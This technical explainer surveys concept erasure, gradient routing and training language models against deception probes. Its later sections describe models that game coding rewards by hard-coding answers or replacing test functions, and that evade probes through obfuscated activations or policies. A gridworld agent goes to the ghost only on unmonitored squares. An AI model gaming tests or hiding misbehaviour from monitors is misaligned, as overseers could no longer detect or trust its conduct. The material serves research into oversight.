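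Now suppose two equally common groups have different means, μ₁ and μ₀. A linear classifier with w = 0 ignores h and gives each group a probability of one half. The gradient of its cross-entropy with respect to w is −(μ₁ − μ₀)/4, which is nonzero because the means differ. A small step in w along μ₁ − μ₀ therefore lowers the loss, so some linear classifier beats guessing.

The LEACE formula makes the means equal while changing the representations as little as possible, in mean squared distance, among all edits that combine a matrix and a constant shift:

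r(h) = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean. The matrix W rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated, P keeps only the directions that covary with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Computing these takes one pass over the data to collect averages and covariances. The method is clearly more stable than an adversary because it involves no training and so cannot oscillate.

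LEACE also discards much less. It removed 17 dimensions from BERT's representations to erase part of speech, an attribute with 18 values. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 and still left the attribute partly readable. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's occupation fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between men and women in how often it predicted the right occupation fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But refitting the classifier on the erased representations brought the gap back up to 0.158, so giving men and women the same average representation does not guarantee that a classifier will treat them equally.

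### What a linear guarantee leaves out

A small example shows how much can survive. Let z be the attribute and s an unrelated feature, each +1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of the other. The representation is

h = (s, s × z)

h is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when z = +1, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when z = −1. Both groups have mean (0, 0), so LEACE leaves the data unchanged.

A linear classifier gives each point a score a + b·s + c·s·z, whose average is a in both groups. By the convexity argument, its cross-entropy is at least

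½ ln(1 + e^(−a)) + ½ ln(1 + e^a) = ½ ln(2 + e^a + e^(−a)) ≥ ½ ln 4 = ln 2

This is the same loss as guessing. Yet the attribute can be fully recovered by multiplying the two coordinates, since s × s × z = z. A network with two hidden units can also extract it. If one unit computes the positive part of h₁ + h₂ and the other the positive part of −(h₁ + h₂), their sum is 2 when z = +1 and 0 when z = −1.

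The guarantee doesn't even limit a linear classifier's accuracy. The score h₁ + h₂ − 1 is positive only at (1, 1), so its sign correctly classifies three of the four points, or 75%. Its cross-entropy is about 1.00, well above ln 2, because it assigns high confidence to the wrong label at (−1, −1). Ordinary training minimises the loss, so it would never choose this classifier. A trained linear probe that outputs a constant is therefore weak evidence that the attribute has been erased.

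Real representations behave much like the example. After Ravfogel and colleagues' 35 rounds on GloVe, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still got 85.0%. The choice of attacker matters too. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, did no better than chance on the same vectors, so the erasure would have looked complete if they had used only that classifier.

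He and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 2026 with LEACE, four image models and 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They measured leakage by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with the attribute above a random image without it, so guessing scores 0.5. On the images they had used to fit LEACE, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new images it scored between 0.538 and 0.554, because means estimated from one sample don't match exactly in another. A small neural network scored between 0.863 and 0.903.

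### When the attribute goes with the task

He and his colleagues also show that erasing an attribute across a whole population can leave it readable among people who share a task label. Their medical example uses chest X-rays. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute is the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Tubes treat collapsed lungs, so 88% of the images with a tube show the condition, compared with 11% of those without.

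A linear score might average 1 for images with a collapsed lung and 0 for the rest, whether or not there is a tube. Across the whole dataset, images with a tube would then average 0.88 and images without one 0.11. LEACE requires these two averages to be equal, so the score must either stop separating collapsed lungs from the rest or start to depend on the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues prove that this conflict arises whenever the task and the attribute are associated.

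On the X-rays, LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUROC for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, while a nonlinear one lost only 0.021. An attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. A common audit would have missed this because it compares an attacker who sees only the representation (0.804) with one who sees only the diagnosis (0.886). Since the first scores lower, the representation appears to reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis. When He and colleagues erased the tube information separately within each diagnosis, the linear classifier's AUROC rose to 0.865, and the attacker did no better than before.

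The proof in Elazar and Goldberg's appendix has a gap for the same reason. They argue that, on balanced data, a representation with no trace of race would give both groups the same error rate on happy tweets, and likewise on sad ones. They show that two sums are equal and conclude that their terms are equal too, which doesn't follow. In the sign example, let s be the true sentiment and let the model output only s × z. This output is independent of race, but among happy tweets it is always right for one group and always wrong for the other.

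### Removing nonlinear traces

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no efficient method can block every nonlinear attacker without damaging the representation, unless the developer knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, a representation could hold the attribute in encrypted form. Newer methods are designed only to defeat the attackers that people actually use.

Akbari and colleagues penalise the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which measures how strongly smooth functions of the representation correlate with functions of the attribute. With a suitable choice of functions, it is zero only when the representation and attribute are independent. They can compute it directly from a batch of data, so they need no adversary. Their method, Obliviator, passes the representations through a series of encoders that each remove a little more information about the attribute.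 On both DIAL tasks, it reduced the accuracy of the best of several nonlinear attackers to about chance. With access to the task labels, it lost little accuracy on sentiment or mentions.

This is good evidence that the leakage Elazar and Goldberg found was avoidable. Obliviator lost more task accuracy when it had no task labels and when one race wrote most of the happy tweets and the other most of the sad ones. It lost less with newer language models. For example, it removed gender from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's representations of biographies with only a mild loss of accuracy on occupations. As with any test of this kind, the result covers only the attackers Akbari and colleagues tried.

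In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) match the whole distribution of representations across groups, not only the mean. Attackers' performance at recovering the attribute fell to near chance, but mainly when the method kept few dimensions. In its standard form, the method was poor at removing strong linear traces.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) show that, under strict conditions, no attacker can recover the attribute. They train an encoder together with a decoder that receives the attribute separately, like the one in the earlier penalty based on mutual information. They prove that if the decoder reconstructs every input perfectly and the encoder's output is independent of the attribute, the output keeps everything about the input except the attribute.

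The proof assumes that the attribute is independent of everything else in the input, which is rarely true of people's attributes. In biographies, for example, gender is correlated with occupation. In a simulation, small departures from independence did only small damage. The proof also describes an ideal end point that training may not reach. Developers can therefore use the theorem as a goal for training, but not to certify a particular trained model.

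### The price of perfect removal

Even a perfect method can be costly when the groups differ in the thing the model should predict. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, put a lower limit on the cost. If a representation carries no information about group membership, any classifier that uses it makes positive predictions at the same rate in both groups. This property is known as demographic parity. For a classifier with demographic parity, Zhao and Gordon prove that

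error rate in group A + error rate in group B ≥ |base rate in A − base rate in B|

The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is positive. Suppose the positive label means that a person would repay a loan, and the base rate is 70% in group A and 40% in group B. If the classifier approves the same share p of each group, its error rate in group A is at least |0.7 − p|, because it has to mislabel at least enough people to turn 70% into p. In group B, its error rate is at least |0.4 − p|. The two error rates add up to at least 0.3 for any p, so whatever encoder is used, at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more.

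Partial removal relaxes the limit. If approval rates may differ by 0.1, the two error rates must sum to at least 0.2. Errors here are disagreements with the recorded labels. If past discrimination shaped those labels, some of these errors may be corrections.

In the balanced tweets, both groups had a base rate of 50%, so the lower limit on the sum of their error rates was zero, and the theorem did not rule out Elazar and Goldberg's encoder hiding race completely without losing accuracy. In their unbalanced version, one group wrote most of the happy tweets and the other most of the sad ones. With an 80:20 split and groups of equal size, the two error rates must sum to at least 0.6 if race is completely hidden, which caps overall accuracy at 70%. Their model reached 76.8% with an adversary, so some trace of race must have remained if they measured accuracy on tweets with that same split.

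Zhao and Gordon tested adversarial training on census data in which 31% of men and 11% of women earned over $50,000. Without an adversary, the error rates for men and women summed to 0.275, and their rates of positive predictions differed by 0.189. With an adversary weight of 5, the difference fell to 0.032 and the sum of the error rates rose only to 0.295. Raising the weight to 50 reduced the difference only slightly more, to 0.028, but increased the sum to 0.360. The theorem's lower bound on the sum is about 0.17 at either weight, so it doesn't explain the last increase. The strong adversary probably caused most of it by disrupting training.

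### From attributes to behaviours

If a developer trains a language model until a probe no longer detects deception, the probe's result is weak evidence that the deception is gone, just as an adversary's 50% accuracy was weak evidence that an attribute had been removed. A better test uses several kinds of attacker on data from other sources.

The limits of linear erasure also apply to a popular way of suppressing a behaviour, which is to find a direction in the model's activations associated with the behaviour and delete it. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this is a special case of LEACE, for activations with zero mean and with uncorrelated directions of equal variance. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so after the deletion they can in principle still use a feature such as s × s × z that no linear probe detects.

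Linear erasure can still change what a model does. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove parts of speech at every layer of several language models, working from first to last because each edit changes what later layers receive. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, the loss on ordinary text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. The model evidently relied on the linear form of this information and couldn't easily use whatever nonlinear traces remained. However, parts of speech matter in almost every sentence, and Belrose and colleagues note that nobody had yet tried the method on much narrower concepts.

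The goal of making a trait unreadable does not carry over to suppressing unwanted behaviours, because a model often needs to represent what it should avoid in order to behave well. The filtered models that learned to refuse medical questions presumably did this. Suppose a model should refuse every question about making pathogens and answer all others, so the base rates for refusal are 1 and 0. If its representation contained no information about the topic, then by Zhao and Gordon's bound its error rates on the two kinds of question would sum to at least 1, which is no better than refusing at random. Similarly, a model that can't represent deception would have trouble recognising a scam.

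Labels are also harder to get for cheating than for the age of a tweet's author, which doesn't depend on the model and can be recorded once. Whether a model is cheating depends on what it writes, which changes during training, so a classifier fitted to earlier cheating may not fit later cheating.

The erasure formulas also assume that the encoder is no longer being trained. Belrose and colleagues suggest building LEACE into training to prevent a model from ever using a given concept, but they leave open whether gradient descent would bypass the constraint by encoding the concept nonlinearly.

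## How does gradient routing confine a behaviour, and what is absorption?

Unlike the erasure formulas, which edit a trained network, gradient routing acts during training. It confines an unwanted capability to parameters that the developer later deletes. The main reason to prefer it to data filtering is absorption, in which what the network learns from relevant data that wasn't routed also collects in those parameters. Cloud and colleagues often saw this when they routed only part of the relevant data.

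### Masking the backward pass

A network's computation forms a graph, in which each node is a number or list of numbers that feeds into later nodes and finally into the loss. To find the slope of the loss at a node, ordinary training works backwards and adds up the contributions from all the nodes it feeds. Gradient routing multiplies each contribution by a weight α, which the developer can set differently for each training example:

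D(v) = Σ α(v,u) × D(u) × ∂u/∂v, summed over every node u that v feeds

D(v) is the routed derivative at node v. The calculation starts at the loss, where D = 1, and gives the ordinary gradient if every α is 1.

For example, suppose v feeds two nodes, p = 3v and q = 4v, and the slope of the loss is 1 at p and 0.5 at q. The ordinary slope at v is 1 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5. Setting α to zero on the connection to q reduces the slope at v to 3, so the parameters before v are updated only through p. The network's output doesn't change, because α applies only in the backward pass.

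In code, this takes one line for each masked layer:

activation = mask × activation + (1 − mask) × detach(activation)

The detach function copies the activation's value but blocks its gradient. The two terms add up to the original activation, but the gradient passing back through it is multiplied by the mask. A mask of 1 therefore leaves the gradient unchanged, 0 blocks it and a negative mask reverses it. Cloud and colleagues masked only a few layers, so the extra computation was negligible.

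### Splitting a code for digits

The first experiment used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs the input from it. The encoder turned each image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers. Gradients from images of 0 to 4 could flow back only through one half of the code, and gradients from images of 5 to 9 only through the other half. To encourage the halves to specialise, training also penalised the size of the numbers in the code and correlations between the halves.

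To test the split, the researchers trained two more decoders, called certificates, to reconstruct all ten digits from only one half of the code each. Their gradients never reached the encoder, so, like the attackers in earlier experiments, they measured what the code contained without influencing it. The table gives the average pixel error, over 20 runs, for the certificate trained on the half assigned to digits 5 to 9.

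| Training of the encoder | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and both penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Both penalties, no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Digits 5–9 only, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Digits 5–9 only, with a size penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |

With routing, the certificate produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. Leaving out data may not be enough, as the third row shows. The encoder in that row was not trained on any 0s or 4s, yet its code was detailed enough to reconstruct them as well as the digits it had trained on. Encoding the omitted digits and encoding the others are entangled skills, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes.

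The last row shows that the size penalty produced most of the separation without any routing, while routing without penalties produced none. Routing makes it possible for a single model to handle all ten digits and still keep them apart. The certificates had the same architecture as the main decoder, so a stronger one might have recovered more.

### Stories with missing labels

For language models, Cloud and colleagues used a procedure they call Expand, Route, Ablate. The developer adds new neurons to some layers, routes the forget data to them throughout training, and then deletes them. The researchers tested it on a model with 28 million parameters trained on 400,000 simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a tree, forest or woodland, about a fifth of the total.

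They added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers. In forget stories, the mask on the original neurons depended on how strongly each word was associated with the forget set. For "tree" the mask was −0.75, so the original neurons learned to make the word less likely while the new ones learned to predict it. "Bird" appears in both kinds of story but is more common in those with trees, and its mask was about 0.27. For words such as "the", the mask was close to 1. After deleting the new neurons, they repaired some of the damage by training on 64 retain stories, usually for no more than two steps.

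They then hid some of the labels, so every method treated the unlabelled forget stories as ordinary ones. They measured how much each method raised the loss on forget stories, and how much of that rise remained after retraining on 64 of them. With partial labels, routing did better than data filtering on both measures. In a control model with the same new neurons but no routing, deleting them had almost no effect.

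With complete labels, the advantage disappeared, and filtering resisted retraining best. RMU, a method that fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal representations of forget data, raised the loss most at first, but retraining undid most of its effect. After correction for the general damage routing caused, routing and RMU resisted retraining about equally well. Applying RMU after routing worked better than either alone.

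### The absorption hypothesis

Filtering and routing used the same labels, so something must have stopped the unlabelled stories from teaching the retained neurons as much as they taught a filtered model. Cloud and colleagues propose an explanation in three steps:

1. Routed data create features in the chosen region that are useful for a broader task.
2. These features also help to predict related data that the developer did not route, which reduces the errors on those data.
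3. Smaller errors produce smaller gradients, so the rest of the network does not learn the same features.

A model with one feature shows how this could work. Let its prediction be a + b, where a is a parameter in the region to be deleted and b is one that stays. Both start at zero and the right answer is always 1, so the error is e = 1 − a − b. Every forget example raises a by ηe, where η is the step size. Only unlabelled examples, a share u of the forget data, also raise b. The two parameters therefore grow in the ratio 1 to u until they add up to 1:

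a = 1/(1 + u) and b = u/(1 + u)

If half the labels are missing, b ends at 1/3, so deleting a removes two-thirds of what the model learned. Filtering would discard the labelled half, but the unlabelled half would still train b to 1. The result also depends on the order of the data. If all the labelled examples came first, a would reach 1, the error would fall to zero and b would not change.

Absorption requires the region to take part in the forward pass on unlabelled data. DEMix (Gururangan et al., 2021) gives each domain its own expert module and runs only the module that matches an example's label. If the one-feature model worked this way, only b would contribute to the output on unlabelled examples. The error would be 1 − b, whatever the value of a, and b would again rise to 1.

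The story experiment supported this. Cloud and colleagues gave DEMix one expert for labelled forget stories and another for everything else. Whenever less than 100% of the forget stories were labelled, deleting the forget expert lowered the loss on forget stories. The other expert was better at predicting them because it had trained on far more text, including all the unlabelled forget stories.

*Selective modularity*, a 2025 research agenda for gradient routing, describes the same problem with gates that switch a module on and off. Gates make deletion less disruptive because the network has sometimes been trained with the module off. But a module that is off during a harmful example can't absorb anything from it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) combines DEMix-style modules with gradient routing and switches modules on and off in both the forward and backward passes, so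 its method may face this trade-off.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish routed to a small set of "forget" parameters. After training, they ran new stories through the model without masks and measured the gradient in each set of parameters relative to the size of those parameters. Spanish text produced much larger relative gradients in the forget parameters than English text did. This supports the first two steps of the hypothesis. The evidence for the third is weaker because the two languages produced similar relative gradients in the retain parameters. The model had also been trained with perfect labels, so the test shows how unlabelled text would affect an already specialised model, but not how specialisation develops when labels are missing.

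The negative masks on the original neurons complicate the story result. In the one-feature model, suppose labelled examples push b down at 0.75 times the normal rate. If half the labels are missing, b ends at 0.11, compared with 0.33 without this push. If no labels are missing, a ends at 4 and b at −3, so they partly cancel. Deleting a then leaves only b, and the model predicts worse than if it had never seen the data.

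Cloud and colleagues worried that such a "tug of war" might explain their results. They compared the routed model with one trained only on retain stories. The routed model had higher loss on forget-story words that had not been routed, so suppression of the routed words can't be the whole explanation. Its writing does show some suppression, though. In a story about a girl named Lily, it left out a noun after "big": "they found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy."

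### How far does absorption reach?

The unlabelled stories were a random sample of the forget set. In practice, unlabelled cases are more likely to be ones that the labelling method can't recognise, so absorption would have to extend to data that differ from the labelled examples.

Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on a single word, "California", in a model with 303 million parameters. Each layer of a language model reads from a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, and adds its output back. Whenever the next word was "California", the researchers blocked the gradient through every entry of this list except the first, in layers 6 to 18. After training, they compared the first entry with the vectors the model uses to score possible next words. "California" was the closest match, followed by words such as Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida and Sacramento. Adding −30 to the first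 entry as the model generated text made it write about California and other states.

This is weaker evidence for absorption than it may seem, because language models usually give related words similar vectors. If training moves the vector for "California" towards one entry, the vectors for other states may follow without the model learning anything differently. *Selective modularity* lists as an open question when routing changes a network's structure and when it only rotates one the network would have had anyway. The list of nearby words also can't show whether the model represents Oregon elsewhere.

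The virology experiment did include deletion. The model had 0.7 billion parameters and trained on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text, with some papers on biological threats mixed in. The researchers routed just 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. At first, deleting these neurons raised the loss more on general text (by 1.94) than on virology (by 1.69).

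They then trained the model for 32 steps on general text, followed by 20 steps on two virology documents. The loss ended 0.182 above its original level on virology and 0.032 above on general text. The model therefore gave the correct next token about 17% less probability on virology and 3% less on general text, as a geometric average. Leaving out the 20 routed tokens reduced the virology increase only to 0.171, so the effect extended well beyond those tokens.

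However, the comparison was uneven, because the general training used 4,096 passages while the virology training repeated two documents. In a fairer test, the researchers later retrained the model on its original mix of data, which included some of the virology papers. The loss on general text returned almost to its old level, while the loss on virology stayed about 0.1 above its old level, a smaller effect than in the first test. In a forum comment, Sanderson judged from the original figures that partly labelled routing still resists relearning much less well than filtered pre-training, but is feasible in more situations.

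### A gridworld with few labels

Another experiment used reinforcement learning to train an agent on a 5 × 5 grid with two target squares, a diamond and a ghost. The researchers wanted the agent to reach the diamond, but they could tell which target it had reached only if that square was under oversight, which happened at random with a fixed probability. The agent could see which squares were under oversight, so it could learn to behave well only on those.

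The agent's network had a diamond expert, a ghost expert and a gate that mixed their outputs. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching either square. If an episode ended under oversight, the gradient went only to the expert for the square reached, and an extra loss term trained the gate to favour that expert. All other episodes updated the whole network. After training, the researchers fixed the gate so that only the diamond expert was active.

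They compared this with two alternatives. Ordinary training gave the agent a reward of −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and 1 for reaching any other target. The resulting agent avoided ghosts under oversight but went to unmonitored ones when they were closer than the diamond. Filtering trained the agent only on episodes with known outcomes. With less than 40% oversight, that agent never learned the right behaviour, however long it trained.

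The routed agent performed better than both at low levels of oversight and still had some success at 1%. At 5%, it did about as well as the alternatives at 30%. At 10%, the researchers also tried an idealised filter that could see the true outcome in a random tenth of all episodes. The filtered agent needed three to four times as much training to reach the routed agent's level, but its final return was about 0.2 higher. The routed agent almost never sought out the ghost alone, but it would walk into one that lay on its shortest path to the diamond.

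Both the gate and the routing were necessary. Without routing, the experts didn't specialise reliably. When routing was kept but the gate was fixed at equal shares, they specialised early in training and then, on average, lost the specialisation.

### Does routing prevent gaming?

Cloud and colleagues argue that routing avoids gaming because it leaves the training objective unchanged, so hiding a cheat brings no extra reward. *Selective modularity* illustrates the choice with a teacher who can catch only some cheating. Punishing cheating during the midterms teaches students to hide it, but the teacher could instead wait and introduce anti-cheating measures at the final exam. The 2026 forum post *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* also calls the method "not adversarial".

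The argument is right about the incentive, and Ward and colleagues' number game supports it, but an unchanged loss guarantees less than it seems to.

If absorption fails, the retained parameters learn the cheats that the monitor misses, as they would with a filter, even though the model has no incentive to hide anything. In the gridworld, the reward did not rule out a diamond expert that sought ghosts on unmonitored squares. Absorption probably prevented this, but the experiment can't show that it would in general.

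These experiments also partly changed the objective. In the gridworld, the labels entered the loss through the term that trained the gate. In the story model, a mask of −0.75 moved the original neurons in the direction that increased the loss on labelled words. Gradient reversal flips the sign in the same way, but applies it to an adversary's predictions instead of the model's own. If the reversal were too strong, it could make training unstable. In the one-feature model with complete labels and a mask of −1, a would rise and b fall by the same amount at every step, so the error would never shrink and both would grow in magnitude without limit.

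With masks of 0 and 1, the one-feature model is stable because a and b both move to reduce the same error, so they don't circle the way the encoder and adversary did in the game of xy. A developer could still reintroduce gaming by hand, for example by trying many settings and keeping whichever model the monitor flags least.

### What routing costs

In the story experiment, loss on the retain stories rose as the researchers routed more data. In a test with 100 classes of images, splitting an image classifier's internal representation into two halves significantly reduced its accuracy. Preliminary checks suggested that routing caused this drop, not the penalty on the size of the representation.

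Some of the damage comes from where the developer puts the mask. Cloud and colleagues masked activations, which also changes the gradients of earlier layers. A layer that reads x from the residual stream and adds m(x) produces x + m(x). If m has a slope of −1.5 at that point, the true slope of the output with respect to x is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Blocking the gradient through m makes backpropagation use a slope of 1 instead, which has the opposite sign, so the earlier weights move in the wrong direction.

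Masking activations also fails to block some updates from the forget data. Inside the layer, a matrix W₁ produces hidden activations h, and a second matrix W₂ maps them to the output W₂h. The gradient for each entry of W₂ is the gradient at the corresponding output multiplied by an entry of h. A mask on the gradient at h stops W₁ from learning but doesn't change this product, so the forget data still update W₂, including the parts that remain after deletion.

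Masking parameters avoids both problems. The program computes the ordinary gradient everywhere, then sets it to zero for the parameters that an example may not update. Shilov and colleagues compared the two approaches by training a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia while trying to keep knowledge of biology out of the final model. With activation masks, the final model's losses on biology and on other topics roughly matched those of a filtered model 20% of the way through its training. With parameter masks, the loss on general topics matched that of an unfiltered model trained with about 5% less computation.

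*Selective modularity* recommends parameter masks and suggests occasionally training the model with the forget region switched off, so that deleting the region disrupts the model less. This needs care if labels are incomplete, because any unlabelled forget data in those steps would train the retained parameters with no active forget region to absorb it.

The choice of settings also affects the results. Cloud and colleagues found that sending forget data to attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, did more damage after deletion than sending it to ordinary neurons. In the digit experiment, most other settings still produced different average errors for the two groups of digits, but they separated the reconstructions less clearly. Cloud and colleagues compare choosing masks to choosing a network's architecture, which developers do largely by intuition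 and small trials.

Better masks can't solve the problem of entanglement. If cybersecurity research and criminal hacking require the same skills, deleting those skills makes the model worse at both. Cloud and colleagues suggest that the disposition to hack for harm might be easier to isolate than the skill. But once a disposition is deleted, other parts of the network have to handle situations they never handled in training, and the model may behave incoherently. Further training could repair this, but it could also bring the disposition back. A developer who deletes a capability instead can retrain more freely, as long as the new data don't teach it again.

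### No direct comparison with gradient reversal

A search for this report found no experiment that applied both gradient reversal and gradient routing to the same task. Cloud and colleagues discussed adversarial methods as related work but did not test any. In the number game, Ward and colleagues compared routing to a reward penalty and several other methods, but not to gradient reversal.

The closest result comes from Easley and Farquhar, whose comparison did not include routing. They found that gradient reversal worked less well than their own method, which trains the classifier and the model in separate phases. They suggest this is because a confident classifier passes back little gradient on the representations that the model most needs to change.

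The digit experiment would be a good way to compare gradient routing with adversarial removal. An adversary could try to reconstruct the digits 0 to 4 from the half of the code that isn't meant to hold them, and its gradient would be reversed before reaching the encoder. Newly trained decoders could then test both methods. Elazar and Goldberg's tweets would suit routing less well, because a mask applies to a whole tweet or word. Routing every tweet by one group to a separate region would confine what the network learned about sentiment from those tweets, along with the traces of who wrote them.

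## What happens when a model is trained against a detector of deception or reward hacking?

In experiments up to late 2026, models trained against a detector of deception or reward hacking sometimes became honest and sometimes kept cheating in ways the detector missed. Fairly small changes in the set-up can determine which happens.

A language model can pass a deception detector by telling the truth, whereas an encoder in the fairness experiments could defeat its adversary only by hiding the attribute. Unlike the fairness adversary, the deception detector is meant to stay accurate and detect no deception, because a detector that performs no better than chance would miss any deception that remained. Most experiments on training against detectors keep the detector frozen, which avoids the cycling of adversarial training, but the detector goes out of date as the model changes.

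### In the loss or in the reward

The most direct way to use a probe is to add its score to the loss. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, did this while fine-tuning Gemma-3-1B, a small open model, on toxic internet comments:

L = L_LM + λ p(h)

L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting text, h is the average activation in one layer, and p(h) is the frozen probe's estimate of the probability that the text is toxic. For a logistic probe with weights w, the gradient of the penalty with respect to h is λ p(1 − p) w. If p is 0.9 and λ is 1, the gradient is 0.09w, so training pushes h in the direction −w, where the score falls fastest. Because the comments are fixed, the model can lower the penalty only by representing them differently, not by writing something milder.

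The penalty had little effect. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, and the penalty lowered this to 35%, a difference of three replies on 100 test prompts. The probe used in training became slightly less accurate, but new probes trained afterwards detected toxicity about as well as before. Each method had only one training run, so these small differences are weak evidence.

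The alternative is to subtract the probe's score from the reward in reinforcement learning:

J = E[R(y) − α p(h)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is the model's response, R(y) is its reward for the task, and α sets the size of the penalty. The trained model produces y with probability π(y), and the original model with probability π₀(y). The KL divergence grows as the trained model moves away from the original, and β sets how strongly training discourages this.

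Because the probe reads the activations of the model in training, a change in the weights can affect the expected score in two ways:

slope of E[p] = E[p × slope of ln π(y)] + E[slope of p with y held fixed]

Gradient descent on the first term makes low-scoring responses more likely, while gradient descent on the second changes how the model represents a given response. Reinforcement learning for language models normally uses policy-gradient methods, which treat the reward as a plain number and so use only the first term. The penalty in Wehner and Fritz's loss uses only the second term.

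Wehner and Fritz also tried using the probe only to choose between outputs. The original model wrote five replies to each prompt, and they trained it to prefer the reply with the lowest probe score to the one with the highest. Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and new probes still detected toxicity with an AUROC of 0.93. When they used an ordinary text classifier to choose the replies instead, toxicity fell further, to 11%, but new probes had an AUROC of only 0.77. These figures also come from single runs.

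### The Obfuscation Atlas

Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, added a deception probe to the reward for a programming task. The model writes a short Python function and can see the test that determines its reward. In one example, the function should add up the cubes of the first n odd numbers, and the test checks that the answer for n = 2 is 28. A correct solution returns n²(2n² − 1). A function that returns 28 for every input also passes this test but fails the hidden ones. A length penalty makes such hard-coding the strategy that earns the most reward, according to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a forum review of research on training against model internals.

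The researchers trained the probe in a different setting. They took chats in which a model had stated something true or false, added a question asking whether it had responded truthfully, and filled in the answer "Yes". The linear probe used the activations at "Yes" to classify whether that answer was a lie. Before reinforcement learning, it also detected hard-coded programs well.

After training, the probe was run on each response twice, once with the trained model's activations and once with the original model's. If only the original model's activations trigger the probe, the trained model's internals have changed. If neither set does, the text itself gets past the probe.

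| Outcome | Does the model cheat? | Probe on the trained model | Probe on the original model, same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | No | Silent | Silent |
| Blatant deception | Yes | Flags it | Flags it |
| Obfuscated activations | Yes | Silent | Flags it |
| Obfuscated policy | Yes | Silent | Silent |

In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, obfuscated activations appeared even under standard reinforcement learning with no penalty, and obfuscated policies appeared when Taufeeque and colleagues added the probe to the reward. Raising both the penalty weight (α) and the KL weight (β) produced more honest models, and with β at 0.1 the models were reliably honest. These honest models performed about as well as models trained without an incentive to hard-code. The paper's conference abstract states that a strong enough penalty and KL term reliably produce honesty, while the abstract on FAR.AI's website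 claims only that they can produce it.

Deception probes can fail after training that does not penalise the model for being detected, and a developer who also used a penalty might wrongly blame it for the failure. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* reports that the AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66 after ordinary reinforcement learning. The share of responses that endorsed hard-coding as acceptable rose from 10–40% to 45–65%. A new probe trained on examples of hard-coding still detected it perfectly, so the models apparently still represented hard-coding, but no longer as a form of deception.

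*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe's AUROC can fall below 0.5 because of the data it was trained on, as well as because the model has started to hide the truth or stopped representing it. In a simple game, models had to report a secret bit (0 or 1) to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. The true bit and the answer the game calls for are the same for allies and opposite for rivals, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could be tracking either. On one model that always lied to rivals, such a probe scored 0.006, while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The prompt stated the bit, so the second probe may have read a retained copy of it. Jayabahu does not claim that this ambiguity caused the drop in *The Obfuscation Atlas*.

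### Does a reward penalty leave the activations alone?

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that a penalty in the reward encourages obfuscated policies but not obfuscated activations, because policy-gradient methods omit the second term of the gradient. In their runs, the penalty did not increase the drift in activations.

Critics doubt that this will hold under longer training. They point out that the same weights produce both the text and the activations, and that reinforcement learning favours any combination that earns more reward. Undetected cheating may be rare at first, but training at the scale developers use could find and amplify it. Defenders reply that the gradient never rewards a model for representing the same response differently. For example, rotating all of a model's internal features, and rotating them back wherever later layers read them, would not change its output.

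The defenders are right about any single response, but every update also changes weights that the model uses for other responses, and the proof does not determine how the activations for those responses will change. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* cites an experiment by Gupta and Jenner in which about 30% of the evasion remained when the original and trained models processed identical text. That experiment rewarded the model for the behaviour the probe detected, so no honest response could earn a high reward.

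Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) provide stronger evidence against the claim in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems in which it could earn full reward by replacing the test function with its own. Under a probe penalty, the model first adopted cheats that the probe had detected poorly from the start. Once cheating was common, the model's activations shifted so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. The shift was concentrated in the layer the probe read and a nearby one. When the researchers discarded flagged responses instead of penalising them, some models still cheated, but their activations did not shift this way. This suggests that the penalty, rather than the cheating, caused the shift.

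Different settings may explain part of the disagreement. Wong and colleagues set β to 0.001, while the runs that Taufeeque and colleagues found reliably honest used 0.1. This comparison is rough because the two experiments scaled their rewards differently.

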